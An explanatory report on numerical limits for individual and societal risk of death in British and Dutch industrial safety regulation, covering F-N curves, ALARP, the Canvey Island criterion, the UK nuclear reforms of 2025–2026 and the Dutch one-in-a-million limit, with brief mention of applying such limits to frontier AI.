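# Individual and societal limits on the risk of death in industrial safety regulation, and their transfer to AI

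## How the risk of death is measured and limited

Chemical plants, fuel depots, dams and nuclear power stations can kill people who live nearby. Governments permit them because of what they produce, and in many countries the safety regulator has set numerical limits on that risk. Individual limits cap the chance that an activity kills a particular person within a year. There are also societal limits, which apply to accidents that kill dozens or hundreds of people at once. More recently, people working on AI safety have proposed similar limits for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day.

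In this field, a risk always combines a likelihood with a harm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates industrial safety in Britain. Its 1988 guide for the general public, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, distinguishes the event, its probability and the severity of its consequences. Because the probabilities are small, analysts write them as powers of ten. A frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year means one chance in 10,000 each year. Duijm's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009) points out that this amounts to an average of one accident in 10,000 years at a single plant, or one a year among 10,000 similar plants, and that the accident could still happen tomorrow.

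Everyday risks give a sense of scale. According to HSE, a person in Britain had about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in a traffic accident, 1 in a million of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million of dying from lightning. An extra risk of one in a million every year shortens an average life by about a day, according to *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter for engineering students.

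### Risk to one person

Individual risk is the chance per year that a given activity kills a given person. For a single type of accident, TU Delft calculates it by multiplying the yearly probability of the accident by the probability that the person dies if it happens. If a tank has a 10⁻⁴ chance of exploding each year, and someone in a nearby house would have a 1 in 100 chance of dying in the explosion, that person's individual risk is 10⁻⁶ per year. If several types of accident are possible, the analyst adds up the risks from each.

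A person's individual risk does not depend on how many other people are in danger. *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (Baybutt, 2012) gives the example of two plant operators who work in the same spot. Each has the same individual risk as a lone operator would have. An accident that would kill Operator A and four other people adds to A's individual risk in the same way as an accident that would kill only A.

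It is less obvious who "a given person" should be. People have different routines, and some are frailer than others. Calculating the risk for each of them would take too much work, as Baybutt notes, so analysts usually construct a hypothetical person with a typical pattern of life. Dutch law leaves out the pattern of life altogether. The decree on external safety in Staatsblad (2004), the Dutch bulletin of laws, defines location-based risk as the chance per year that a person who stayed continuously and without protection at one place outside the plant would die as a direct result of an accident at the plant involving a dangerous substance.

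Location-based risk is the risk of death to a hypothetical person who stays at one spot all the time. The definition suits planners who must decide where houses may go, although nobody lives this way. Duijm argues that assumptions about people's movements add nothing to an understanding of the risk around a plant. Because location-based risk belongs to the place, an analyst can map it as contours joining points of equal risk, whether or not anyone lives there. *Risk metrics*, a reference page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), notes that the measure takes no account of actual exposure or population. It gives the highest risk a person could run at that spot, and a resident who spends half the week elsewhere runs less. A limit of 10⁻⁶ on location-based risk is therefore somewhat stricter than the same limit applied to a person with ordinary habits.

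### Risk to many people at once

Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill several people at once, though its exact definition varies. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment for land use* (O'Donnell, 2009), written for HSE, defines it as the relationship between the frequency of accidents and the number of people who suffer a specified level of harm. In the Netherlands, the *Reference Manual Bevt Risk Assessment* (2023), from the national public health institute RIVM, and a municipal policy in the local authorities' gazette, Gemeenteblad (2025), count only accidents that kill at least ten people. Duijm reports that practice also differs on whether to count a plant's own workers and those of neighbouring firms.

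The 1988 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes an ideal measure called "detriment". To calculate it, an analyst would put a money value on the deaths, the ruined land and plant, and the shock to social and political life, and multiply each by its probability. HSE conceded that there were no agreed accounting conventions for doing this. It instead used the probability of an accident that kills roughly a given number of people, with the other harms "borne in mind".

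Analysts usually show societal risk with an F-N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both scales are logarithmic because the values span many powers of ten. An accident that kills 40 people also counts as one that kills ten or more, so the curve can only stay level or fall as N rises. Analysts calculate most F-N curves for accidents that have never happened, but they can also draw them from records, as HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* does for fatal rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001.

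Expected deaths per year, also called potential loss of life, summarize the same information in one number. The analyst multiplies the frequency of each accident by the deaths it would cause and adds the results. The total is easy to understand and compare, but many small accidents and one rare catastrophe can produce the same total. *An overview of quantitative risk measures for loss of life* describes about 25 other measures, some of them for economic damage. The limits in use for industrial plants are mostly based on the measures defined here.

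### A worked example

Take an imaginary plant with three possible types of accident.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Medium | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Large | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |

The F-N curve is easiest to build from the right, starting with the worst accident. Only the large accident kills 100 people, so F(100) = 10⁻⁵. Both the large and the medium accident kill ten or more, so F(10) = 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. All three kill at least one person, so F(1) = 1.11 × 10⁻³. The curve is flat between these points because no accident at this plant kills, say, 30 people. It therefore looks like a staircase with three steps, dropping to zero beyond 100 deaths.

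Adding the last column gives 3 × 10⁻³ expected deaths per year, or one death about every 330 years on average. Gexcon's *Calculating Societal Risk*, the documentation for a commercial risk program, equates expected deaths with the area under the curve. On linear scales, that area consists of bars of width 1: one of height 1.11 × 10⁻³ (for N = 1), nine of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ (for N from 2 to 10) and ninety of 10⁻⁵ (for N from 11 to 100), which also total 3 × 10⁻³.

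Now suppose that 3,000 people live around the plant and share the risk evenly. Expected deaths equal the number of people times their individual risk, so each neighbour's individual risk is 3 × 10⁻³ divided by 3,000, or 10⁻⁶ per year. If the same accidents threatened 30,000 people, again evenly, each would face only 10⁻⁷. Judged by individual risk, the second plant looks ten times safer. Yet its accidents are just as frequent and kill just as many people. (Real risk is never so even. It is highest near the fence, and Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, accordingly multiply the individual risk at each point by the population density there and integrate over the whole area.)

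Expected deaths also don't show how many people a single accident could kill. The example plant has the same expected deaths as a plant whose only possible accident kills one person, at a frequency of 3 × 10⁻³ per year, and as a plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people, at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. With 3,000 neighbours, the individual risk is 10⁻⁶ per year in every case. Only the F-N curve distinguishes a plant that can never kill more than one person from a plant that can kill 100 at once.

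A regulator needs individual risk to see whether anyone bears an unfair share of the danger, and societal risk to see how much harm the activity can do at once. TU Delft calls the first concern equity and the second total effect, and illustrates the difference with a car that has a 10⁻⁵ chance per year of causing a death through a technical failure. On average, 1,000 such cars would cause one death per century, and 10 million would cause 100 deaths per year, though the risk to each driver is the same. Because these deaths happen one at a time, they raise the expected total more than the frequency of large accidents.

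Around a fixed plant, limits on individual and societal risk also differ in the area they cover. Duijm explains that a limit on location-based risk keeps houses out of a zone close to the plant. A toxic cloud may reach well beyond that zone, though too rarely to push anyone's individual risk over the limit. If a crowd gathers there, for example in a stadium, the plant could still cause a disaster even though each person's individual risk may be acceptable. A check on societal risk is meant to identify such cases.

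### Where the numbers come from

The example assumed its frequencies. In practice they come from quantitative risk analysis, which calculates the frequencies and consequences of accidents from failure data, models and judgement. The analyst first lists what could go wrong, such as a ruptured tank or a broken pipe, and assigns each failure a frequency, usually from records of similar equipment. HSE publishes a set of failure rates for this purpose. An event tree then sets out what could follow each failure, such as whether the gas ignites at once, later or not at all. The analyst uses consequence models to estimate how far the fire, blast or toxic cloud would spread in different weather and what fraction of the people exposed to a given dose would die. Population data show how many people are present by day and by night and how many are indoors. Adding up the risk of death from all accidents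 at each point on the map gives the location-based risk, and combining the number of deaths in each accident with its frequency gives the F-N curve.

Frequencies quickly become small in such a tree. Suppose that a tank ruptures with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, that the gas fails to ignite immediately in half of the cases, and that the wind blows towards the houses a fifth of the time. The frequency of a gas cloud over the houses is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁵ per year. The method can estimate the frequency of events that nobody has observed, which is its strength but also the reason critics doubt its reliability. The estimate also depends on the purpose of the analysis, so the same plant can have two different F-N curves. According to O'Donnell, a plant operator may aim for a best estimate from the site's own data, whereas a regulator who advises on land use generally uses data typical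 of the industry and errs on the side of caution.

### Lines, limits and targets

A regulator can limit individual risk with a single number. For societal risk, it can draw a criterion line on the F-N graph and ask that the plant's curve stay below it. The usual formula for the line is F = C/Nᵃ, where F is the permitted frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, C is the permitted frequency of accidents with one or more deaths, and a sets how fast F falls as N increases. On logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with a slope of −a. A slope of −1 means that accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, and a slope of −2 means they must be a hundred times rarer.

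A regulator can also fix the line by its slope and a single anchor point. One of Baybutt's examples passes through ten deaths at 10⁻⁴ per year with a slope of −1, so C is 10⁻³. It permits accidents with 1,000 or more deaths at a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year. With a slope of −2 through the same point, the permitted frequency falls to 10⁻⁸ per year. The slope makes little difference near the anchor point but a very large one for accidents that kill far more people. Some lines also have a cut-off, a number of deaths beyond which no frequency is acceptable.

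Anyone setting such a line must decide whether it covers one plant, a kilometre of railway or a whole national industry. Two copies of the example plant side by side would double every frequency on the curve. Baybutt points out that a company whose plant exceeded the criterion by a factor of two could, in theory, pass by splitting it into two facilities, without reducing the risk.

The legal force of a risk figure matters as much as its size. A limit is a level of risk that an activity may not exceed in ordinary circumstances. A target is a level that the regulator wants plants, often new ones in particular, to reach, though it can allow exceptions for good reasons. A "no further action" level is a risk so low that the regulator does not ask for more safety measures.

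Two of these can appear on the same graph. Environment Project 112, a Danish study from 1989 that Duijm reviews, recommended an upper line starting at 10⁻⁴ per year for accidents with at least one death, and a second line a hundred times lower. Above the upper line the risk was unacceptable, and below the lower one no further measures were needed. Between them, operators had to reduce the risk as far as they reasonably could.

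Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany have turned these measures into rules for real sites in different ways. An individual risk of death of one in a million per year recurs in these rules, but in Britain it is the level below which the regulator usually stops asking for further safety measures, while in the Netherlands it is a legal limit for homes. The limits on large accidents differ by factors of a hundred to ten thousand, so the example plant can pass in one country and fail in another. Specialists also disagree on whether 100 deaths in one accident should count for more than 100 separate deaths, and on whether anyone can estimate such small risks well enough to enforce a limit. These disagreements also matter for proposals to set such limits for frontier AI.

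## How the United Kingdom defines tolerable risk

Britain's safety regulator sets an upper limit on risk, above which an activity cannot normally continue, and a much lower level, below which it does not usually press for further reductions. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further step would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Even below the lower level, they still have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions.

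The framework grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the inquiry in 1986, thought the public had too little information to understand how the authorities regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the "tolerable" levels of risk to workers and the public. According to HSE, people had until then tended to leave questions about the size of industrial risks to experts, some of whom said openly that the public only wanted to believe there was no risk.

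HSE published its answer, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, in 1988. Michael Barnes QC examined it closely at the next nuclear inquiry, into Hinkley Point C, and HSE issued a revised edition in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to all the industries HSE regulates.

HSE distinguishes Layfield's word, "tolerable", from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". A risk can be tolerable in HSE's sense even if some of the people who bear it object.

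The case for a range rather than a single limit draws on experience with hazards such as asbestos, lead and radiation. A maximum exposure has to be high enough for inspectors to measure and for the most difficult workplaces to meet, so many employers can easily do better, and the British approach requires them to. The ceiling protects people whose safety would be too expensive to justify on cost alone, and an employer has to meet it even if that means going out of business. The duty to reduce risk below the ceiling also becomes stricter as technology improves, without any change to the numerical limits.

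### Where the individual limits come from

Four figures for individual risk appear in the 1992 text.

| Risk of death per year | Who bears it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Workers in any industry | Limit of what is tolerable |
| 1 in 10,000 | Members of the public near any large industrial plant | Limit of what is tolerable |
| 1 in 100,000 | Members of the public near a new nuclear power station | Benchmark for new stations |
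| 1 in 1 million | Anyone | Upper edge of what is broadly acceptable |

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks of the most dangerous ordinary jobs. Despite gaps in the statistics, it judged that about 1 in 1,000 per year was the highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Coal-face miners, roofworkers and offshore oil workers were in the riskier groups, but only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced a risk above that level. HSE therefore set the limit at 1 in 1,000 per year for any large part of a working life. The figure shows how dangerous the worst large occupations were at the time. It is weaker evidence that workers in them thought the risk reasonable, since some may have had little choice of work.

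Barnes suggested a further limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average risk across a plant's workforce. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because the average depends on whom the operator counts. Including temporary staff, or employees who never work with radiation, can change the average without changing anyone's risk. HSE thought the figure more useful as a check for managers.

HSE set the limit for the public by dividing the workers' limit by ten, a factor it chose by judgement. It noted that the result, 1 in 10,000, happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, and that the average person's yearly chance of contracting a fatal cancer was far higher, at 1 in 300. But HSE also said elsewhere in the text that people demand that the risks others impose on them be very low compared with those they take for themselves, which is an objection to the traffic comparison.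 A driver gains something from the journey, while someone who lives beside a chemical plant may gain little from the plant.

Barnes also proposed a stricter figure for the public, 1 in 100,000. HSE interpreted this as his condition for accepting Hinkley Point C, not as a rule for every plant in the country. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and made Barnes's figure a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because it judged that a new station could broadly achieve it and that analysts could measure whether it had. Unlike the other figures, this one is based on what engineers could build. HSE estimated that most people living near a station built to this standard would face a risk of around 1 in a million, though a few might face a risk slightly above the benchmark.

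The lowest figure is the risk below which it becomes unreasonable to consider further improvements that cost money. HSE suggested one in a million a year, which it compared with the risk of being electrocuted at home. It conceded that such a risk was "not altogether negligible", but observed that people do not worry about it or change their behaviour if they gain some benefit and someone takes proper precautions. In 2001 HSE added a comparison with the risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 per year averaged over a lifetime. An extra one in a million raises that risk by one part in 10,000. HSE also pointed out that electricity kills some people each year but saves many more by providing light, heat and life support.

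These comparisons suggest that people don't need to spend much effort on a one-in-a-million risk of death from a useful activity. They don't show that anyone may impose such a risk for no benefit, or that imposing a higher risk is wrong.

HSE applies stricter figures when it advises local authorities on new buildings near hazardous plants. It calculates the chance that a person would receive at least a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, one that could kill susceptible people and would injure or severely distress most others. In the 1992 text, HSE treated a chance above 10 in a million per year as substantial for a housing development of 25 or more people, and a chance below 1 in a million as negligible. It lowered the negligible level to 1 in 3 million for developments with many especially vulnerable people. When the chance fell between the two levels, HSE considered the size and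 type of the development. HSE explained in 2001 that it is stricter about new developments because refusing permission for them costs little compared with making an existing development safe.

### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

A regulator can decide whether a risk is low enough in several ways. It can ask whether anyone bears more than a fair maximum (equity), whether the cost of a precaution is in proportion to the harm it would prevent (utility), or whether the operator uses the best available controls (technology). HSE argued in 2001 that each of these tests fails on its own. Limits based on equity often lead analysts to assume the worst case, so they overestimate risks and spend too much on reducing them. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper bound on the risk to any one person. If every firm had to use the most advanced controls, furniture makers would need to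 keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

The British framework combines the tests. Equity matters most above the limit, where normally no benefit justifies the risk, and costs and benefits matter most below it. Technological standards supplement both throughout. In practice, operators start with the technological standards. HSE expects them to follow established good practice, as set out in regulations, approved codes and recognized standards, whatever their calculated risk, and in most cases it considers that enough. Operators assess the risk further where no relevant good practice exists, or where HSE thinks it inadequate.

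For major chemical sites, HSE's now withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations) condensed the duty into two questions for the operator: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? The operator had to adopt any measure that made engineering sense unless they could show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

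In the example plant from the previous section, the largest accident kills 100 people and accounts for 10⁻³ expected deaths per year. In 2008 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million. Eliminating the large accident would therefore be worth £1,650 per year, or about £50,000 over 30 years, ignoring discounting and savings such as avoided damage to the plant. If costs only had to match benefits, the operator could refuse to spend more than £50,000. The requirement of gross disproportion multiplies that limit by what HSE called the proportion factor. With a factor of ten, the operator would have to spend up to about £500,000.

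The factor should rise with the risk, so that a plant just below the ceiling must spend more for the same reduction in risk than one near the bottom of the range. HSE mentioned ten as a suggested maximum but acknowledged that how the factor should change with risk was still unclear, which leaves much to the inspector's judgment.

In practice, few decisions involve such a calculation. In 1992 HSE reported that its nuclear inspectors had found only limited use for it in assessing reactor designs. They could not estimate the probabilities of rare accidents accurately enough, and designers could not easily separate the cost of a safety feature from the rest of the design. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent review commissioned by the prime minister, found that a large majority of the nuclear industry's ALARP assessments still relied on qualitative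 arguments.

The upper limits on individual risk decide even fewer cases. In 2001 HSE remarked that they "rarely bite", explaining that it had derived them from the activities that are hardest to control and that most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Even the highest of these is about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. However, these are industry averages and could conceal much higher risks in particular trades, a weakness HSE had also found in Barnes's average.

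Its other explanation was that activities with such high individual risks also arouse public concern, which often determines whether the risk is tolerated before the individual limit does. Public concern can lead to strict regulation even where the risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the authorities introduced licences for commercial providers of adventure activities. HSE noted that the historical risk of death was low and that such licensing was normally reserved for activities such as making explosives or running nuclear plants.

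If the ceiling rarely constrains anyone, most of the protection has to come from the duty to reduce risk below it. The safety of a British plant then depends largely on how well operators and inspectors apply ALARP.

### Canvey Island and the 50-deaths criterion

HSE had more difficulty with accidents that kill many people. It could not calculate the total "detriment" that it wanted to limit, so in 1992 it looked for large risks that the country already lived with. One was an accident at the industrial installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames, that could harm the surrounding population. HSE had studied the site at length and estimated that, after safety improvements, the chance of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 per year. The other was a freak tide overtopping the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. The barrier's specification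 required the chance of this to be less than 1 in 1,000 per year.

HSE inferred from these two cases that 1 in 1,000 per year was perhaps the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster when it had little choice, and that 1 in 5,000 was a better aim. Where society had a choice, as with nuclear power, it might reasonably demand a lower risk. HSE called these "rough comparisons". They are rough because one case concerns existing industrial plants and the other a defence against nature, and because both frequencies describe what the authorities had settled for at a particular place.

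HSE compared the risk of nuclear accidents with the risk at Canvey Island. Its reference accident would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, either at once or through cancer years later. HSE estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would have about the same chance of causing several hundred deaths as the installations at Canvey. In 1988 it had suggested that one such accident in 10,000 years was just tolerable for a whole programme of reactors. In the revised edition, HSE replaced this limit with a proposed limit for each plant, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and the government would have to decide on new stations one at a time.

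The Canvey figure became a formal criterion in 1991, when the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances was studying the transport of hazardous materials and needed a standard for seaports and for road and rail routes. According to HSE, the committee used the second Canvey report to identify a risk that the authorities had deemed just tolerable, a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident with 500 deaths. It made the permitted frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths, without an extra allowance for public aversion to large accidents. The committee then applied the criterion elsewhere so that no community near a major route would face a higher societal risk than the people of Canvey. It justified this by the similarity of the hazards and the scrutiny that the Canvey studies had received in public inquiries and in Parliament.

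In 2001, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* proposed to regard an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. It again cited Canvey Island, where ministers had judged the risk after improvements to be just tolerable, and said that the Advisory Committee had endorsed the limit. But the committee had endorsed that frequency for accidents with 500 deaths. It assumed that the tolerable frequency should fall in proportion as the number of deaths rises, so its limit for 50 or more deaths would have been 1 in 500 per year, which makes the 2001 limit ten times as strict.

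HSE did not explain the change in the 2001 text. It may have intended the new criterion particularly for hazards that society has some choice about accepting, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate, and it had suggested in 1992 that such cases might call for a lower risk. That would explain why the criterion became stricter, but not why it did so by a factor of exactly ten. The earlier change from 1,500 "casualties" to 500 deaths is easier to understand, because casualties can include the injured. The frequency stayed at 1 in 5,000 in all three versions while the size of the accident changed, so the decision on Canvey Island supports the final criterion only loosely.

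HSE also limited the criterion to a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warned that the criterion might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

The example plant would meet the criterion easily. The only possible accident there that would kill 50 or more people has a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, a twentieth of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. Each of the plant's 3,000 neighbours faces an annual risk of death of one in a million, which is at the upper limit of the broadly acceptable range. The operator would still have to follow good practice and adopt any further measure that was reasonably practicable.

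In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE stated that its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, so a plant that exceeded the limit for accidents with many deaths would not necessarily have to change. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily and could delay larger ones until old equipment needed replacing. The limit was therefore much less strict in practice than the word "intolerable" suggests.

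### Guidelines that become targets

HSE has always opposed applying its figures mechanically. In 2001 it described them as guidelines to be used with common sense, "not intended to be rigid benchmarks". But engineers need a number when they decide how reliable a safety system must be, and HSE's figures are the obvious source.

The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies' risk targets vary widely. Their main example is layer of protection analysis, a simple method for checking whether a plant has enough independent safeguards against a particular accident. Companies set their own targets for these analyses, and the paper describes similar plants with similar hazards whose targets differ by orders of magnitude, often without a stated reason. Some companies aim for the broadly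 acceptable line, while others choose a point within the tolerable range.

Some of the differences come from mistakes. One is to assume that a limit of 10⁻⁵ per year for one person becomes 10⁻⁶ for each person when ten are exposed, although individual risk does not depend on how many others are in danger. Another is to compare the risk from a single accident with a limit meant for all the risks a person faces. According to Stanley and colleagues, such errors can leave one plant with too little protection and another with an expensive automatic shutdown system it does not need. They base this on their own consulting work and a review of company guidance, so it is good evidence that the errors occur but little evidence of how often.

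More seriously, a target can distract people from the duty it was meant to serve. Stanley and colleagues see a practical advantage in aiming for the broadly acceptable line, since a company that reaches it has less to prove about ALARP. But they warn that people easily lose sight of ALARP altogether in these analyses. Under HSE's guidance, an operator within the tolerable range still had to make a specific case that no further measure was reasonably practicable. An operator in the broadly acceptable range could rely on codes and good practice, but only if these were up to date and relevant to the site. HSE also told inspectors to treat calculated societal risks as rough indications.

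In the nuclear industry, critics make the opposite complaint, that operators and inspectors keep cutting risks that are already tiny. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over from HSE's nuclear inspectorate, translates the framework into pairs of figures. In each pair, the "basic safety level" is the limit of what is tolerable, and the "basic safety objective" is the level below which ONR's inspectors need not scrutinise the risk further. ONR says its accident targets are not legal limits and derive from arguments at public inquiries and from British policy statements.

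The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce explains how an annual risk of one in a million was converted into a radiation dose. The conversion uses the standard assumption that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% per sievert, with no safe threshold. Dividing 10⁻⁶ by 0.05 gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, per year, which ONR adopted as its objective for people living near a nuclear site in normal operation. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts per year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. ONR's objective is more than a hundred times lower, and the Taskforce considers it overly conservative.

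That comparison alone does not show that 0.02 millisieverts is the wrong translation of one in a million. By the same arithmetic, 2.7 millisieverts carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400 per year, more than the British limit for a member of the public near an industrial plant. Either the model overstates the harm from small doses, as some critics believe, or people live with a larger risk from nature and medicine than they would tolerate from a factory. Only the first would show that the translation is wrong.

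The Taskforce's claims about behaviour are better supported. It found that operators and regulators treat the objectives as goals to reach, although defenders of the objectives say they only tell inspectors when to stop. When the designers of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor sought approval in Britain, they added costly ventilation filters that cut emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Some inspectors also objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, although that position is standard for this type of reactor. One alternative would have required a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

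These cases were selected from a review meant to speed up nuclear construction, and they do not show how much safety the same habits have added elsewhere. They do match practice in the chemical industry, where companies also use the broadly acceptable line as a design target. Under HSE's framework, firms are supposed to use judgement about each further precaution, but a firm that wants to avoid an argument with the regulator has good reason to aim for a numerical target instead, even at high cost.

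### The nuclear reforms of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed to change both the lower boundary and the duty above it. It wanted the government, rather than the regulators, to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. The government would then direct regulators to presume that a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is as low as reasonably practicable, unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. Under current policy, ONR's inspectors may stop seeking further reductions in risk at that level, but an operator who could reasonably do more must still do so. The proposal would come close to creating a level at which operators may also stop reducing risk, which Britain has so far avoided.

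The Taskforce also wanted to abolish the test of gross disproportion. Courts have disagreed over this test. In *Baker v Quantum*, the Supreme Court judge Lord Mance called it "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that simply requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the recommendation as a way to give effect to that remark. Under the replacement, a measure would have to be proportionate in light of the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, the cost, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. If "proportionate" meant that costs need only match benefits, the most the example plant could be required to spend on eliminating its large accident would fall from about £500,000 to about £50,000.

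The UK government accepted the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its detailed response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), was more cautious on these points. The government said it was not reviewing the tolerability framework, the model of radiation harm or the legal dose limits. It would convene an expert panel to define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector and clarify what regulators should expect below the broadly acceptable level. The panel was to report by June 2026. The government planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of the year rather than abolish it, after a consultation meant to ensure that the public and workers kept the same level of protection.

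A new definition of proportionality could affect sectors well beyond nuclear power, because the duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act, which covers employers generally. In May 2026 officials told non-governmental organisations that no definition existed yet and that they were studying the effects on other sectors, according to UK government minutes (2026). *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, raises a separate concern that the reforms might reduce regulatory independence.

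A panel under Lord Vallance now oversees the reforms and reports to the prime minister's office, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). ONR has also been revising its Safety Assessment Principles, which contain the numerical objectives the Taskforce criticized. The public consultation on the revision closed on 18 September 2026, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

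## How the Netherlands made one in a million a legal limit

In the Netherlands, a municipality may not zone land for a housing estate where a person who stayed there all year would have more than a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by an accident at a nearby plant. The argument for this limit starts from equal treatment. The country is small and crowded, so homes and chemical plants compete for the same land. If officials weighed costs against benefits case by case, some residents would carry far more risk than others for the sake of the economy. A legal limit gives everyone the same minimum protection. Residents can check on a map whether the limit is met, and do not have to prove that a safer arrangement would be worth the money.

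In its fourth environmental policy plan, in 2001, the government stated that people could count on a minimum level of safety where they lived. For accidents with many victims, officials had to openly weigh the risk against the benefits of the activity and the available alternatives. The External Safety Decree, published as the *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* in Staatsblad (2004), put both parts of the policy into law.

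### From dikes to filling stations

Dutch officials first set numerical safety standards for floods. Engineers used to raise dikes to slightly above the level of the last flood. In the 1930s, according to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, the civil servants Van Veen and Wemelsfelder began using tide records to estimate how often the sea would reach a given height. Their work led to a warning in 1939 that the dikes in the southwest were too low. The government did not act on it, and in 1953 a storm surge killed 1,835 people there.

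The Delta Committee, which the government set up after the flood, treated the height of a dike as an economic choice. Jongejan's *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), a Delft thesis on industrial and flood safety, explains that the committee minimized the sum of the investment in dikes and the expected losses from future floods. For the west coast, this led to dikes that could withstand any water level with a chance of at least 10⁻⁴ per year. The Netherlands had thus publicly accepted that no dike is absolutely safe and had quantified the remaining risk.

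The same question arose about industry in the 1970s. A plan to bring supertankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam prompted predictions of explosions as powerful as an atomic bomb. Explosions at two plants owned or co-owned by the Dutch company DSM, at Flixborough in England in 1974 and at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975, did far more damage than experts had thought possible. Drivers were also starting to use liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which meant putting tanks of it at filling stations close to people's homes.

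In 1978 the research organization TNO began a large study of LPG. TNO calculated expected deaths, location-based risk and societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk. In the worst accident it considered, a pressurized tank burst and a fireball followed. TNO did not judge whether the risks were acceptable, because that also depended on economic and environmental questions outside its study.

The government made that judgement in a 1984 policy paper on LPG, which set standards for individual and group risk. It extended them in *Premises for Risk Management*, an annex to the national environmental plan (Beroggi, Abbas and colleagues, *Risk assessment in the Netherlands*, 1997). But the standards were still only policy, and it was unclear how far they bound local authorities. And although an LPG station had to be far enough from houses to get a permit, municipalities had no duty to keep new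 houses away from existing stations.

In 1993 the environment minister promised to put the standards into law. Officials then spent years disagreeing about which level of government should set them and how strictly they should bind town planners. On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential part of Enschede and killed 22 people, and the cabinet promised a draft decree by the end of 2001. The decree came into force in October 2004, according to a policy review by the consultancy Twynstra Gudde.

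### The derivation of 10⁻⁶

The Dutch limit is usually derived from the risk of death in early adolescence, when the risk from all causes is lowest, at about 10⁻⁴ per year. The policy held that an activity imposed by others should add at most one percent to that risk, which is 10⁻⁶ per year. People of other ages have a higher risk to begin with, so the same addition increases theirs by less than one percent.

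Jongejan confirms that 10⁻⁶ is roughly one percent of the death rate in the age group with the lowest rate. The one percent is a choice, and ten percent of that rate would give 10⁻⁵, the individual limit the Dutch government proposed for floods in 2014.

TU Delft teaches a different derivation of the same figure, developed by the government's advisers on flood defences. It also starts at 10⁻⁴, but uses young men's risk of dying in traffic. The advisers multiplied this risk by a factor that depends on how voluntary an activity is and how much the person gains from it. The factor is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for living in an area that could flood, and 0.01 for living beside a factory or an LPG station, which gives 10⁻⁶. The two derivations agree because they start from unrelated death rates that happen to be about the same size, and both divide that rate by 100 for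 a risk that others impose.

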